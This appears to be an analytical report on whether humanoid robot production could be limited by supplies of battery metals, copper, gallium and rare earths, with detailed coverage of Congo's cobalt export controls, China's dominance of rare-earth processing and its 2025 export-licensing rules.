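None of the other metals in a humanoid looks as likely to run short as the rare earths. Adamas Intelligence calculated that 10 billion robots would take 186 years of magnet output at current rates, compared with 14 years of lithium output, 13 of graphite, 8 of cobalt and 4 each of nickel and copper. But buyers can run short of even a plentiful metal when one country stops exporting it, as the Democratic Republic of Congo did with cobalt on 30 November 2026.

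### The battery

Tesla's Optimus has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery pack, which Adamas expects to last about eight hours in mixed work. For its multiples, the firm assumes cells with a high-nickel cathode called NCM 811, whose name refers to eight atoms of nickel for each atom of cobalt and of manganese. By weight, the cathode material is 48 percent nickel, 7 percent lithium and 6 percent cobalt. A gram of it typically stores about 0.72 watt-hours, so the pack needs

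2,300 Wh ÷ 0.72 Wh/g ≈ 3,200 g

of cathode material. That contains about 1.5 kilograms of nickel, 230 grams of lithium and 190 grams of cobalt. The other electrode, the anode, takes roughly 2 kilograms of graphite.

A lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cell contains no nickel or cobalt. It needs nearly as much lithium as a high-nickel cell, about 200 grams for a pack of the same capacity, and slightly more graphite. LFP cells typically store 170 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 260 for high-nickel cells, so the cells would weigh 13.5 kilograms instead of 9. The extra weight would be noticeable in a 60-kilogram robot, but not prohibitive. With only 9 kilograms of LFP cells, the robot would work for a little over five hours per charge instead of eight.

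The table scales the high-nickel pack to a billion robots. The output and reserve figures come from four US Geological Survey (USGS) summaries: *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026), *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026) and *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026).

| Material | Needed for a billion robots (tonnes) | 2025 mine output (tonnes) | Share of output | Share of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
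| Lithium | 230,000 | 290,000 | 79% | 0.6% |
| Nickel | 1.5 million | 3.9 million | 38% | 1.1% |
| Cobalt | 190,000 | 310,000 | 61% | 1.6% |
| Natural graphite | 2.0 million | 1.8 million | 111% | 0.6% |

With LFP cells, the nickel and cobalt rows would be zero. NCM 622, an older cathode, would need a little over twice as much cobalt as NCM 811.

These masses reproduce Adamas's multiples fairly well, which suggests that the firm assumed a pack of about this size. Ten billion robots would need 15 million tonnes of nickel, just under four years of output. They would also need 1.9 million tonnes of cobalt, eight times an annual output of about 240,000 tonnes. Miners now produce 310,000 tonnes a year, so the multiple has fallen to about six.

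The lithium multiple is the most out of date. Ten billion robots would need 2.3 million tonnes of lithium, so a multiple of 14 implies annual output of only about 165,000 tonnes. Jaskula puts output at 222,000 tonnes in 2024 and 290,000 in 2025, a rise of 31 percent. At the 2025 level, the multiple falls to eight. The 68,000 tonnes that miners added that year would be enough for about 300 million robots. In February 2026 Ryan Castilloux of Adamas still put the multiple at "more than 10 times" when speaking to S&P Global, which fits the 2024 output.

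Adamas's figure for graphite seems to count only the mined kind. Dividing 20 million tonnes by 13 gives 1.54 million tonnes, almost exactly the world's mine output of natural graphite in 2024. Battery makers also use synthetic graphite, made mostly from petroleum coke, so the multiple of 13 overstates the difficulty. China is the larger concern, since it mined 82 percent of the world's natural graphite in 2025.

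All these figures assume one pack per robot, which is probably too few. Adamas points out that operators who want robots to work around the clock would keep spare packs on site. Packs also wear out. A robot that never stopped would use about three full charges a day, or 1,100 a year, so if each pack lasted 2,000 charges, it would wear out one about every 22 months. A billion such robots would need about 550 million new packs a year. Unless recyclers recovered metal from the old packs, the new ones would take about a third of today's cobalt output and over 40 percent of today's lithium output.

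### Why miners cannot expand cobalt alone

Almost all cobalt is a by-product of copper or nickel mining. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026) attributes 78 percent of mined cobalt to copper mining, 22 percent to nickel mining and about 1 percent to mines that produce mainly cobalt. Whether a company mines the ore depends mostly on how much it expects to earn from the copper or nickel.

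In 2025 Congo's mines produced 230,000 tonnes of cobalt, according to Ewing, and 3.2 million tonnes of copper, according to the USGS summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). At average 2025 prices on the London Metal Exchange, the copper was worth about four times as much as the cobalt, $31 billion compared with $7.6 billion. Doubling Congo's cobalt output by opening more mines of the same kind would mean producing another 3.2 million tonnes of copper, 14 percent of world output, and finding buyers for it. A higher cobalt price can lead companies to recover more cobalt from the ore they already dig, but only a limited amount.

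The same link can also create a cobalt surplus, because demand for copper and nickel keeps the mines running even when cobalt buyers have enough. Indonesia's cobalt output rose by a quarter in 2025, to 44,000 tonnes, as its nickel industry grew. Mining Technology forecast that Congo's cobalt output would grow 4.4 percent in 2026 despite the oversupply.

### Congo's export controls

Congo mined an estimated 73 percent of the world's cobalt in 2025. That February it banned exports to raise prices, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. According to Ewing, the quotas were 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and up to 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, including 9,600 tonnes for a national strategic reserve. The annual quota was only 42 percent of what Congo's mines produced in 2025.

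In June 2026 Congo's regulator, ARECOMS, ordered exporters to forfeit their unused first-half cobalt quotas and transferred them to a state-controlled entity, according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). The quotas also gave mining companies a reason to focus on copper, according to Ncube's *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (2026). MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) puts cobalt shipments at 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024.

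Prices fell anyway, from about $55,900 a tonne in June to $33,500 in late November, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). ARECOMS blamed weaker consumption, growing stocks and speculation. It suspended all cobalt exports from 30 November, including authorised cargoes that had not yet left, so no export quota is usable at present. Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026) reports that the suspension covers both industrial and small-scale mines and will last until further notice. ARECOMS has promised to review it after four months and revise the quotas in the meantime.

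This poses little risk to robot makers for now. If all 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 had high-nickel batteries, they would have contained about 7 tonnes of cobalt, or about $6 worth per robot at the November price. At far larger volumes, robot makers could still switch to cobalt-free LFP batteries, which Ewing notes already hold a significant share of the Chinese market. Even the suspended quota of 96,600 tonnes would have been enough for about 500 million high-nickel robots a year, though carmakers and phone makers would have wanted most of it.

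### Cobalt in magnets

A robot with an LFP battery may still contain some cobalt in its motors. Makers of NdFeB magnets often replace some of the iron with cobalt, typically 1 or 2 percent of the magnet's mass, to raise the Curie temperature and slow corrosion. In a robot with 3.25 kilograms of magnet, that is 33 to 65 grams of cobalt. Building a billion such robots would take 10 to 20 percent of the world's cobalt. Many magnet grades contain less cobalt or none, so this use is fairly easy to reduce.

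Samarium-cobalt magnets need far more cobalt than the batteries do. Of the two commercial types, SmCo₅ is two-thirds cobalt by weight, and the type based on Sm₂Co₁₇ is about half cobalt because manufacturers replace part of it with iron, copper and zirconium. At 50 percent, 3.25 kilograms of magnet would contain 1.6 kilograms of cobalt, more than eight times as much as the high-nickel battery. A billion robots would need 1.6 million tonnes, five times the world's annual output. The true figure would be higher, since samarium-cobalt is weaker than NdFeB at the temperatures of a robot joint and the motors would need more of it.

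Samarium-cobalt magnets do not need dysprosium, but their buyers still depend on China, which has also controlled samarium exports since April 2025 (USGS, 2026). These magnets could serve a few joints that run very hot. They could not replace NdFeB across a large robot industry unless cobalt mining grew several times over.

### Copper

Published estimates of copper per robot vary widely. A study by S&P Global estimated that operating 10 billion humanoids by 2040 would require another 16.5 million tonnes of copper, or 1.65 kilograms per robot. Adamas's estimate of four years of copper output comes to about 92 million tonnes at today's rate of 23 million a year, or 9.2 kilograms per robot.

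Motor physics favours the higher figure. The NING robot's knee motor, calculated earlier with a rotor 12 centimetres across, needs 125 square centimetres of magnet surface at a shear stress of 20 kilopascals. Dividing that stress by a flux density of 0.8 tesla gives the current that the windings must carry per metre of stator surface:

20,000 Pa ÷ 0.8 T = 25,000 A/m

If the copper can carry 6 amperes per square millimetre without overheating, this takes a layer of solid copper about 4.2 millimetres thick, weighing 470 grams. That is 1.6 times the weight of the magnets in the same motor. At that ratio, a robot with 3.25 kilograms of magnet would have 5.3 kilograms of copper, not counting the loops at the ends of the coils, the copper foil in the battery or the cables. Better cooling would allow thinner windings, but even at 10 amperes per square millimetre the motors alone would contain about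 3 kilograms.

S&P Global's figure therefore looks too low if it covers all the copper in 10 billion robots. It may instead be one year's demand, because the article gives it alongside a projected copper shortfall that appears to be annual. On Adamas's growth path, factories would build about 5 billion robots in 2040, and 16.5 million tonnes would provide 3.3 kilograms for each. Using 9.2 kilograms per robot is more cautious.

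At that mass, a billion robots would need 9.2 million tonnes of copper, which is 40 percent of 2025 mine output but only 0.9 percent of the 980 million tonnes of reserves that Flanagan lists. Copper may be scarce for other reasons. S&P Global projects a shortfall of 10 million tonnes by 2040 without a large expansion of supply, and mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 had an average lead time of 17.9 years. Building a hundred million robots a year would add less than a million tonnes to annual demand.

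Robot makers would be well placed to compete for scarce copper. At the average London price in 2025, 9.2 kilograms of copper cost about $90. Other users can switch more easily to aluminium, which already substitutes for copper in power cable and electrical equipment. Aluminium conducts about 61 percent as well as copper for the same cross-section, so an aluminium wire needs roughly 1.6 times the area. The thicker wire fits on an overhead line but usually not in a motor inside a robot's knee.

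### Frame and electronics

Aluminium and steel supply most of a humanoid's structure. If a 60-kilogram robot contained 20 kilograms of each, a billion robots would need 20 million tonnes of each metal. The world produces more than 70 million tonnes of new aluminium and over 1.8 billion tonnes of steel a year, so the robots would need more than a quarter of a year's aluminium output but only about 1% of a year's steel.

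Magnesium is a third lighter than aluminium, which makes it attractive for limbs, but the industry is much smaller. SunSirs' *China's Primary Magnesium Output Reaches 603,100 Tons in First Half of Year* (2026) implies that China produces 1.2 million tonnes a year. China made 89 percent of the magnesium produced outside the United States in 2022, according to USGS, so world output is probably around 1.35 million tonnes. Assuming that a robot designed to rely heavily on magnesium needs 5 kilograms, the entire supply would be enough for about 270 million robots a year. The operator of the only primary magnesium smelter in the United States filed for bankruptcy protection in September 2025, according to USGS's *Magnesium Metal* (2026). Magnesium is the eighth most abundant element in the Earth's crust, so natural scarcity does not limit supply. A designer who can't get enough can use aluminium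 and accept some extra weight.

Gallium is a metal used in some power transistors, including the gallium nitride chips that control current in certain robot motors. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, puts world production at 900 tonnes in 2025, 99 percent of it from China. A robot must contain very little gallium. If each of its 36 motors had six transistors, each with a gallium nitride film 10 square millimetres in area and 5 micrometres thick, the films would contain about 0.055 grams of gallium in total. Even if chipmakers lost nine-tenths of the metal in production, a billion robots would need only 550 tonnes.

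Producers could also make more gallium, which comes mostly from the processing of bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Schnebele puts existing production capacity at 1,700 tonnes a year, nearly twice current output. Most motor controllers can use ordinary silicon transistors instead of gallium-based ones, though this makes them somewhat larger and less efficient.

Politics threatens the supply of gallium more than scarcity does. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension also covers stricter checks on graphite and the ban on germanium, another chip metal. China has extended it only to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026).

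### Which metal runs out first?

The table ranks the metals by how many humanoids a year would use up all current output. Most rows use 2025 output. The dysprosium and terbium row uses 2024 supply, the NdPr row uses 2025 consumption, and the magnesium row uses the yearly rate implied by China's output in the first half of 2026. The aluminium and steel rows use the round figures given above. The masses for magnesium, aluminium and steel are assumptions, and the mass for gallium is the cautious estimate, which includes production losses.

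| Metal or material | Mass per robot | Robots a year | Ready substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | 57 g Dy-equivalent | 82 million | Partial |
| NdPr | 0.92 kg | 100 million | Partial: ferrite magnets, with heavier motors |
| Magnesium | 5 kg | 270 million | Yes: aluminium |
| Natural graphite | 2.0 kg | 900 million | Yes: synthetic graphite |
| Lithium | 230 g | 1.3 billion | Not yet: sodium-ion cells store less energy per kilogram |
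| Cobalt | 190 g | 1.6 billion | Yes: LFP batteries |
| Gallium | 0.55 g | 1.6 billion | Yes: silicon transistors |
| Copper | 9.2 kg | 2.5 billion | Yes in cables, at a cost in size in motors |
| Nickel | 1.5 kg | 2.6 billion | Yes: LFP batteries |
| Aluminium | 20 kg | 3.5 billion | Yes: steel or plastics, depending on the part |
| Steel | 20 kg | 90 billion | Rarely needed |

Rare earths would run short well before the battery materials, even if the estimates contain large errors. Making a hundred million robots a year would take as much NdPr as the world now uses, but only 11 percent as much natural graphite, 8 percent as much lithium, 6 percent as much cobalt and 4 percent as much copper. Lithium is the hardest battery material to replace, though its output has been growing quickly. Cobalt would be among the first metals to run short only if robot makers adopted samarium-cobalt magnets,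 in which case world cobalt output would be enough for at most 190 million robots a year.

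## Why is most rare earth processing in China?

China's share of the rare earth industry grows at every step from the deposit to the magnet. The country holds about 35 percent of the world's reserves, but it does 61 percent of the mining, 84 percent of the separation and 94 percent of sintered magnet production. Good ore explains much of its lead in mining, particularly for dysprosium and terbium. Companies can ship concentrated ore to a refinery anywhere, so the ore does not explain China's lead in the later steps. Low processing costs and the many magnet makers near the refineries explain more of that lead.

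### China's share at each step

| Step | China's share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 35% | 2025 | S&P Global |
| Mining | 61% | 2025 | S&P Global |
| Separation into oxides | 84% | 2025 | S&P Global |
| First industrial use of NdPr | 86% | 2025 | S&P Global |
| Bonded magnets | 80% | 2024 | IEA |
| Sintered magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |

The row for first use gives the closest available figure for metal making. Nearly all NdPr goes into magnets, so the first companies to use it are mostly makers of metal, alloy or magnets.

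China mined a smaller share of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024 than of rare earths as a whole. Myanmar mined more than 40 percent of the supply of these two metals, according to the IEA, and Myanmar and China together mined about 83 percent, so China's share was at most about 43 percent. But Myanmar's miners send their material to China for refining, and Alden describes production outside the Chinese sphere of influence as negligible. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, reports that China supplied all the terbium compounds and metals that the United States imported from 2021 to 2024. No American company produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities in 2025.

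Published figures for China's share of rare earth refining differ partly because they are for different years. The IEA's 91 percent is for 2024. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the share at 85 percent in 2025, after refiners in the United States and Malaysia raised their output. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, gives the IEA's 2025 figure as 84 percent, the same as S&P Global's. S&P Global's own news service still quoted 91 percent in January 2026.

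China's share of rare earth mining also depends on which elements are counted. USGS estimates that China produced 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide in 2025, or 69 percent. That covers all the rare earths, while the IEA's figure of 60 percent for 2024 covers only the four magnet metals. The 270,000-tonne estimate is also uncertain. It equals China's official production quota for 2024, which leaves out undocumented mining, and the Chinese government did not publish its quotas for 2025, according to USGS's *Yttrium* (2026). The estimate for Myanmar comes from Chinese import records, so it would miss smuggled material.

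Estimates of China's reserves range from 35 to 52 percent of the world total. S&P Global's *Rare earth geology tilts global playing field toward China* (2026) gives 51.8 percent, or 44 million of the 85 million tonnes in the USGS total. The IEA adds reserves reported by the Indian government and gets 48.9 percent. The 35 percent in the table would imply world reserves of about 126 million tonnes if China's were still 44 million. For that figure, S&P Global may have included more deposits or compared only the NdPr in the reserves.

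### How solvent extraction works

Refiners separate rare earths by exploiting small differences in how strongly each one binds to an organic chemical called an extractant. They first dissolve the mixed rare earths in acid, usually hydrochloric acid in China and nitric acid in the French and Estonian plants. They then stir the solution with an oily liquid that contains the extractant, and some of the metal moves from the acid into the oil. When the stirring stops, the oil floats to the top and the two liquids can flow off separately. One round of mixing and settling is called a stage.

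With the usual extractants, heavier rare earths bind more strongly because their ions are slightly smaller. Chemists describe how a metal divides between the liquids by its distribution ratio D, the concentration in the oil divided by the concentration in the acid. For two metals A and B, the separation factor is

β = D(A) / D(B)

A separation factor of 1 would make separation impossible. For neighbouring rare earths it is often only about 1.5 to 3.

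Suppose that β is 1.5 and the acid contains equal amounts of A and B. The oil in balance with it then holds 1.5 parts of A for each part of B, so the metal in the oil is 60 percent A. To improve on this, refiners connect the stages in a chain and run the oil and the acid through it in opposite directions. At one end they wash the oil with acid that already contains purified A, which pushes the remaining B back into the chain. In the ideal case, the ratio of A to B rises by a factor of β at every stage. After n stages it is

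A/B = βⁿ

A is 69 percent pure after two stages, 88 percent after five, 98 percent after ten and 99.9 percent after seventeen. Producing B at the same purity at the other end takes another seventeen, so the chain needs at least 34 stages. Each end would need eight stages at a separation factor of 2.5 and 73 at a factor of 1.1.

A real chain needs more stages than this because the formula assumes that the refiner returns practically all the purified metal to the chain instead of selling it. Each chain also makes only one cut in the series of elements, so splitting a mixture into five products takes four cuts, or at least 136 stages if every cut has a separation factor of 1.5. In practice, refiners use up to hundreds of stages, according to *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2014). They usually save one cut by leaving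 neodymium and praseodymium together.

Dysprosium and terbium are harder to isolate than NdPr, partly because most ores contain so little of them. A metal that makes up 1 percent of a mixture starts at a ratio of 1 to 99, and at β = 1.5 it takes about eleven stages just to reach equal amounts. According to the IEA, separating the heavy rare earths can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating the light ones.

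At the end of the chain, strong acid takes the purified metal back out of the oil. The refiner then precipitates it as a solid and bakes it into oxide. S&P Global estimates that separation costs $15 to $40 per kilogram of NdPr oxide in plants outside China. The chemistry is well known, but running the process is difficult because a change in acidity or flow at one stage affects all the others. Each ore also contains a different mixture, so a refiner needs data on how that mixture behaves. The IEA considers a shortage of this data one of the main obstacles to new plants outside China.

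### Where the heavy rare earths come from

Most dysprosium and terbium comes from clays in southern China and northern Myanmar. These clays form when granite weathers in a warm, wet climate. Rare earths from the rock dissolve and then stick to the clay particles as ions, so the deposits are called ion-adsorption clays. They contain low concentrations of rare earths, but an unusually large share of those are heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium.

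Miners can extract the metals without digging up the hillside by injecting a solution of ammonium sulphate or magnesium sulphate into the ground. The ammonium or magnesium ions replace the rare earth ions on the clay, and the solution carries the rare earths out. The miners then collect the solution and precipitate a mixed carbonate or oxalate. According to the IEA, a hard-rock project costs nearly twice as much to build as a clay project with the same output, and three times as much to run. Clays also contain less uranium and thorium than the usual hard-rock ores, so mining them leaves less radioactive waste to manage.

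The savings come partly from poor control of the solution. Any solution the miners fail to collect carries ammonium, sulphate and heavy metals into groundwater and streams, sometimes above legal limits, and the pollution can continue long after a mine closes. Nobody knows the extent of the damage because much of the mining is illegal or unrecorded. Better practice is possible. Miners can recycle the ammonium sulphate, and the Serra Verde mine in Brazil leaches its clay with salt solutions on a commercial scale.

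Myanmar's mines are in Kachin State, next to the Chinese border. Local political troubles closed the border at the end of 2024, and it reopened only gradually in 2025. China's refiners therefore depend on an unstable neighbour for much of the two metals whose supply they dominate.

### How the industry moved to China

Mountain Pass, a mine in California, began supplying the world market in the 1950s and was the centre of the industry for decades. Its owner stopped separating rare earths there in 1998, after wastewater spills, and stopped mining in 2002, when Chinese producers were selling at lower prices. The mine later reopened, but for years most of its ore went to China. In 2022 American mines produced 42,500 tonnes of rare earths in concentrate, according to the USGS, but American plants made only 95 tonnes of compounds and metals. The country exported 45,900 tonnes of ores and compounds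 that year, slightly more than it mined. By 2025 American plants were making 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals, and exports had fallen to 14,000 tonnes.

Magnet making moved to China later than mining. Researchers at General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals independently invented the NdFeB magnet in the early 1980s. In 1995 General Motors sold its magnet business, Magnequench, to a group that included two Chinese companies, and the new owners moved production to China over the following decade. In 2005 Japan still made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets, about the same share as China, but by 2024 its share had fallen to around 5 percent.

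The Chinese government introduced mining quotas in 2006, at first to protect the southern clays, and by 2012 it also set quotas for separation. Officials enforce the quotas with satellite images, video cameras and checks on invoices. In 2010 China restricted exports, and some prices rose as much as tenfold before the World Trade Organization ruled against the restrictions and China removed them. After 2016 the government concentrated the quotas in six state-owned groups, then merged those groups into fewer. By February 2024 China Rare Earth Group held the entire quota for clay deposits and shared the quota for light rare earths with Northern Rare Earth Group.

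In December 2023, China banned the export of rare earth processing and refining technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. The IEA describes restrictions on nearly every step, including clay leaching, separation, alloy casting and the equipment for pressing and coating magnets. In April 2025, China added export controls on the metals and magnets themselves.

### Which explanation fits best?

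Geology helps explain why most rare earth processing is in China, but it is probably not the main cause. Several analysts whom S&P Global interviewed put it first. Peter Cook of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, said that China "got lucky" with its clays. Nick Trickett, an analyst at S&P Global, said that other countries can cut the cost of energy and regulation but "can't solve geology". This is convincing for dysprosium and terbium. China also has two of the three largest deposits of carbonatite, the rock that supplies much of the world's NdPr. But China's share is higher in the stages after mining than in mining itself, the opposite of what we would expect if ore were the main cause. Chinese refineries have also processed large amounts of ore from Myanmar and California, and Japan made almost half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005 with hardly any ore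 of its own.

Cost is a better explanation for the later steps. The IEA estimates that breaking down hard-rock ore and leaching out the metals costs 2.5 to 10 times as much outside China, because of stricter environmental rules, more expensive chemicals and energy, and the handling of radioactive waste. It does not say how much each of these contributes. Environmental rules probably mattered most for mining and separation, the dirtiest steps. They don't explain magnet making well, since it pollutes less and flourished in Japan.

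Few companies built refineries elsewhere because rare earth prices can fall too low to cover their costs. S&P Global calculates that NdPr oxide has to sell for $75 to $80 per kilogram to sustain more than 90 percent of present and planned output outside China, or $69 to $73 if the plants already exist and need to cover only their running costs. The USGS average price was $124 in 2022 but $55 in 2024. A company that decided to build a plant at the 2022 price could have been losing money on every kilogram two years later.

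Rare earths account for less than 1 percent of a car's value, so carmakers could have paid more for material from outside China without raising their own prices much. They had little reason to while Chinese supply was reliable. But rare earths make up about 40 percent of the cost of a magnet, according to the IEA, so the same difference in price could decide whether a magnet maker stayed in business.

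The Chinese government has lowered producers' costs by providing cheap energy, favourable access to land and research grants, and it gained control over the industry through quotas and mergers. China already made half of the world's sintered magnets by 2005, a year before the first quotas, so the quotas cannot have created its lead. The export restrictions of 2010 may have helped to extend that lead, because they applied to raw materials but not to finished magnets, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to produce inside China.

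China's know-how seems to be more a result of its dominance than its original cause. Americans and Japanese invented rare earth magnets, and American companies were separating rare earths by solvent extraction in the 1960s. Chinese chemists then made important advances, especially Xu Guangxian of Peking University, who in the 1970s worked out how to calculate the design of an extraction chain instead of finding it by trial and error. Decades of large-scale production added practical skills that are hard to learn from publications, such as how to run a sintering furnace for a particular grade of magnet. These skills now protect China's position. The IEA reports that equipment for making metal, alloy and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much from suppliers outside China and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. Only one supplier outside China sells equipment for grain-boundary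 diffusion, the treatment that reduces the dysprosium in a magnet.

The steps stay together because plants need to be near their buyers. A refinery needs customers for its NdPr, and nearly all of them are magnet makers in China. It also has to sell its cerium and lanthanum, which come out of the same ore in larger amounts. A magnet factory needs a steady supply of metal. Anyone who builds only one of these plants in another country will probably have to buy from China or sell to it. The rare earth market is worth only about $6.4 billion a year, so one group of plants can serve most of the world.

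The location of the final customers matters less. S&P Global estimates that products sold in China contain about 62 percent of the world's NdPr, compared with the 86 percent that Chinese industry is the first to use. If every country made magnets only for the products it bought, China would still be the largest producer by far, but factories elsewhere would use about 38 percent of the world's NdPr instead of 14 percent.

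These causes reinforced one another, and nobody seems to have measured them separately. Most plausibly, cheap ore and cheap processing gave China its start, and the cluster of refineries, equipment makers and magnet factories then made it expensive for anyone to leave. China's loss of refining share to subsidised plants elsewhere between 2023 and 2025 supports this account, since ore deposits did not change over that period.

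### Rare earth producers and robot makers

Chinese officials have begun to connect the rare earth industry directly with humanoid makers. On 16 June 2026, senior officials of the China Rare Earth Industry Association met the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a Beijing district government and researchers from the China Iron & Steel Research Institute. Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure-play IPO readiesd, Germany’s NEURA raises $1.4B* reports that they discussed motors for robot joints, magnet grades, miniaturisation and durability. They agreed to set up a permanent, government-backed system of coordination from the mine to the robot manufacturer.

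Adamas Intelligence compares this with the way China built its solar panel industry and suggests watching for long-term purchase agreements or magnet specifications written for robots. A purchase agreement could give Chinese robot makers priority in a shortage. A common specification would let magnet factories produce a few standard parts in large volumes and could keep designers from ordering more heat resistance, and therefore more dysprosium, than a joint needs. So far the parties have agreed only to coordinate, and Adamas reports no volumes, prices or contracts. Humanoids also use too little magnet material now for such an arrangement to affect the market much.

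Some joint development is already under way. On 5 June, Pangoo Power and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Ningbo presented a disc-shaped motor with a magnet material made specially for it. They claimed a power of 25.7 kilowatts per kilogram at 18,000 turns a minute and a torque of 293 newton-metres per kilogram. That power at that speed corresponds to a torque of less than 14 newton-metres per kilogram, so the 293 figure must describe some other condition, perhaps a brief peak at low speed or the torque after a gear. The developers did not disclose the magnet's grade or its dysprosium and terbium content, so the motor's effect on demand for heavy rare earths is unknown.

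## What did China's export restrictions of 2025 do to robot makers, and where do they stand?

China's export restrictions delayed Tesla's Optimus robot in the spring of 2025 and stopped several car assembly lines for days or weeks. They did not visibly slow the growth of humanoid production, most of which takes place in China. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence to ship dysprosium, terbium or magnets that contain them, and that rule is still in force. China announced much broader rules in October 2025 but has suspended them until 10 January 2027. Neither set of rules covers refined neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr).

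### Two rounds of controls

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published the first round of restrictions on 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced steep new tariffs. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium, whether as metal, alloy, oxide or another compound. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets and NdFeB magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. The rules took effect the same day, so foreign buyers could not stock up first.

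Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list, so a magnet maker in Japan or Germany can buy refined NdPr from China without a licence. A robot maker can also buy NdFeB magnets without a licence if they contain no heavy rare earths. But the announcement sets no minimum content for dysprosium or terbium. The mixture of H and SH magnets that Alden assumes for robot joints contains about 1.75 percent dysprosium even after grain-boundary diffusion, so those magnets need a licence.

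The second round came on 9 October 2025, in six announcements summarised by the law firm Pillsbury. They extended the controls to five more elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), none of which a typical robot magnet needs. They also covered battery and graphite materials, industrial diamonds, and equipment for producing rare earths. One of the six, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第62号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), controlled exports of rare earth technology, which according to Pillsbury includes design drawings, process settings and simulation data. It also applied to Chinese citizens and companies that give substantial help to rare earth or magnet production abroad. These technology rules mattered less to robot makers than to anyone trying to build a refinery or magnet factory outside China.

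The most unusual rule applied to goods made outside China. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. These products included magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, and "parts, components, and modules" containing such magnets. Each seller in the supply chain would have to declare to the next buyer what percentage of the item's value came from Chinese rare earths.

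A robot joint would come close to that threshold. A humanoid with 29 joints and 57 grams of dysprosium has about 2 grams in each joint, equivalent to 2.3 grams of oxide. At the European price of May 2025, about $850 per kilogram, that oxide is worth $1.90, so the rule would apply to any joint costing less than about $1,900. At Chinese prices, which were roughly a quarter as high, the cutoff would be closer to $500. The notice does not specify which price to use.

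Most of this never took effect. The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, and only a narrower rule, on foreign companies re-exporting Chinese-made items, began at once. On 7 November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended all six announcements for a year through MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, the ministry extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. Global Trade Alert's *China* identifies the extension notice as Announcement 58 of 2026.

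The suspension has never included the April rules. Pillsbury listed them as valid in November 2025, and *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, described them as still in force on 1 December 2026. News reports that China has "paused its rare earth controls" are misleading for robot makers, because the two metals these companies are most likely to lack are covered by the April rules.

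| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more elements, equipment, technology and foreign-made goods | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| January to June 2026 | Bans on dual-use exports to Japan's military and 40 named entities | In force |
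| 30 November 2026 | Licences for some legged robots and joints, and for robot software and know-how | Starts 29 December 2026 |

### How a licence works

The exporter applies for the licence, so a foreign robot maker usually depends on its Chinese magnet supplier to do the paperwork. China's 2024 regulations on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, require a document from the end user stating what the goods are for. The ministry then has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. An ordinary licence covers one shipment to one end user, while a general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years.

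General licences would remove much of the delay. The US government announced on 1 November 2025 that China would issue them for American users and their suppliers, but Pillsbury pointed out that the Chinese announcements that followed did not mention them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a few large Chinese magnet makers had received the first general licences for some of their customers. These licences probably help a carmaker, which orders the same magnet for years, more than a robotics start-up that changes its motor design every few months and buys a few hundred kilograms at a time.

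The ministry is most likely to refuse an application if the magnets might end up in a weapon. Since December 2024 China has banned exports of all dual-use goods to US military users, and the truce did not lift that ban. A robot company that also sells to the armed forces may therefore struggle to show that its magnets will go only into civilian machines. If reinstated, the suspended October notice would also require case-by-case review of exports for research on artificial intelligence with potential military uses. Officials could put many humanoid developers' research in that category.

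Customs can also delay magnets that are not controlled. The exporter must state on the customs declaration whether the goods are controlled, and customs will not release them while it has doubts. MOFCOM gives reference customs codes for the controlled metals and oxides but not for the magnets. An official cannot tell from the paperwork alone whether a block of NdFeB contains dysprosium, and may want a laboratory test.

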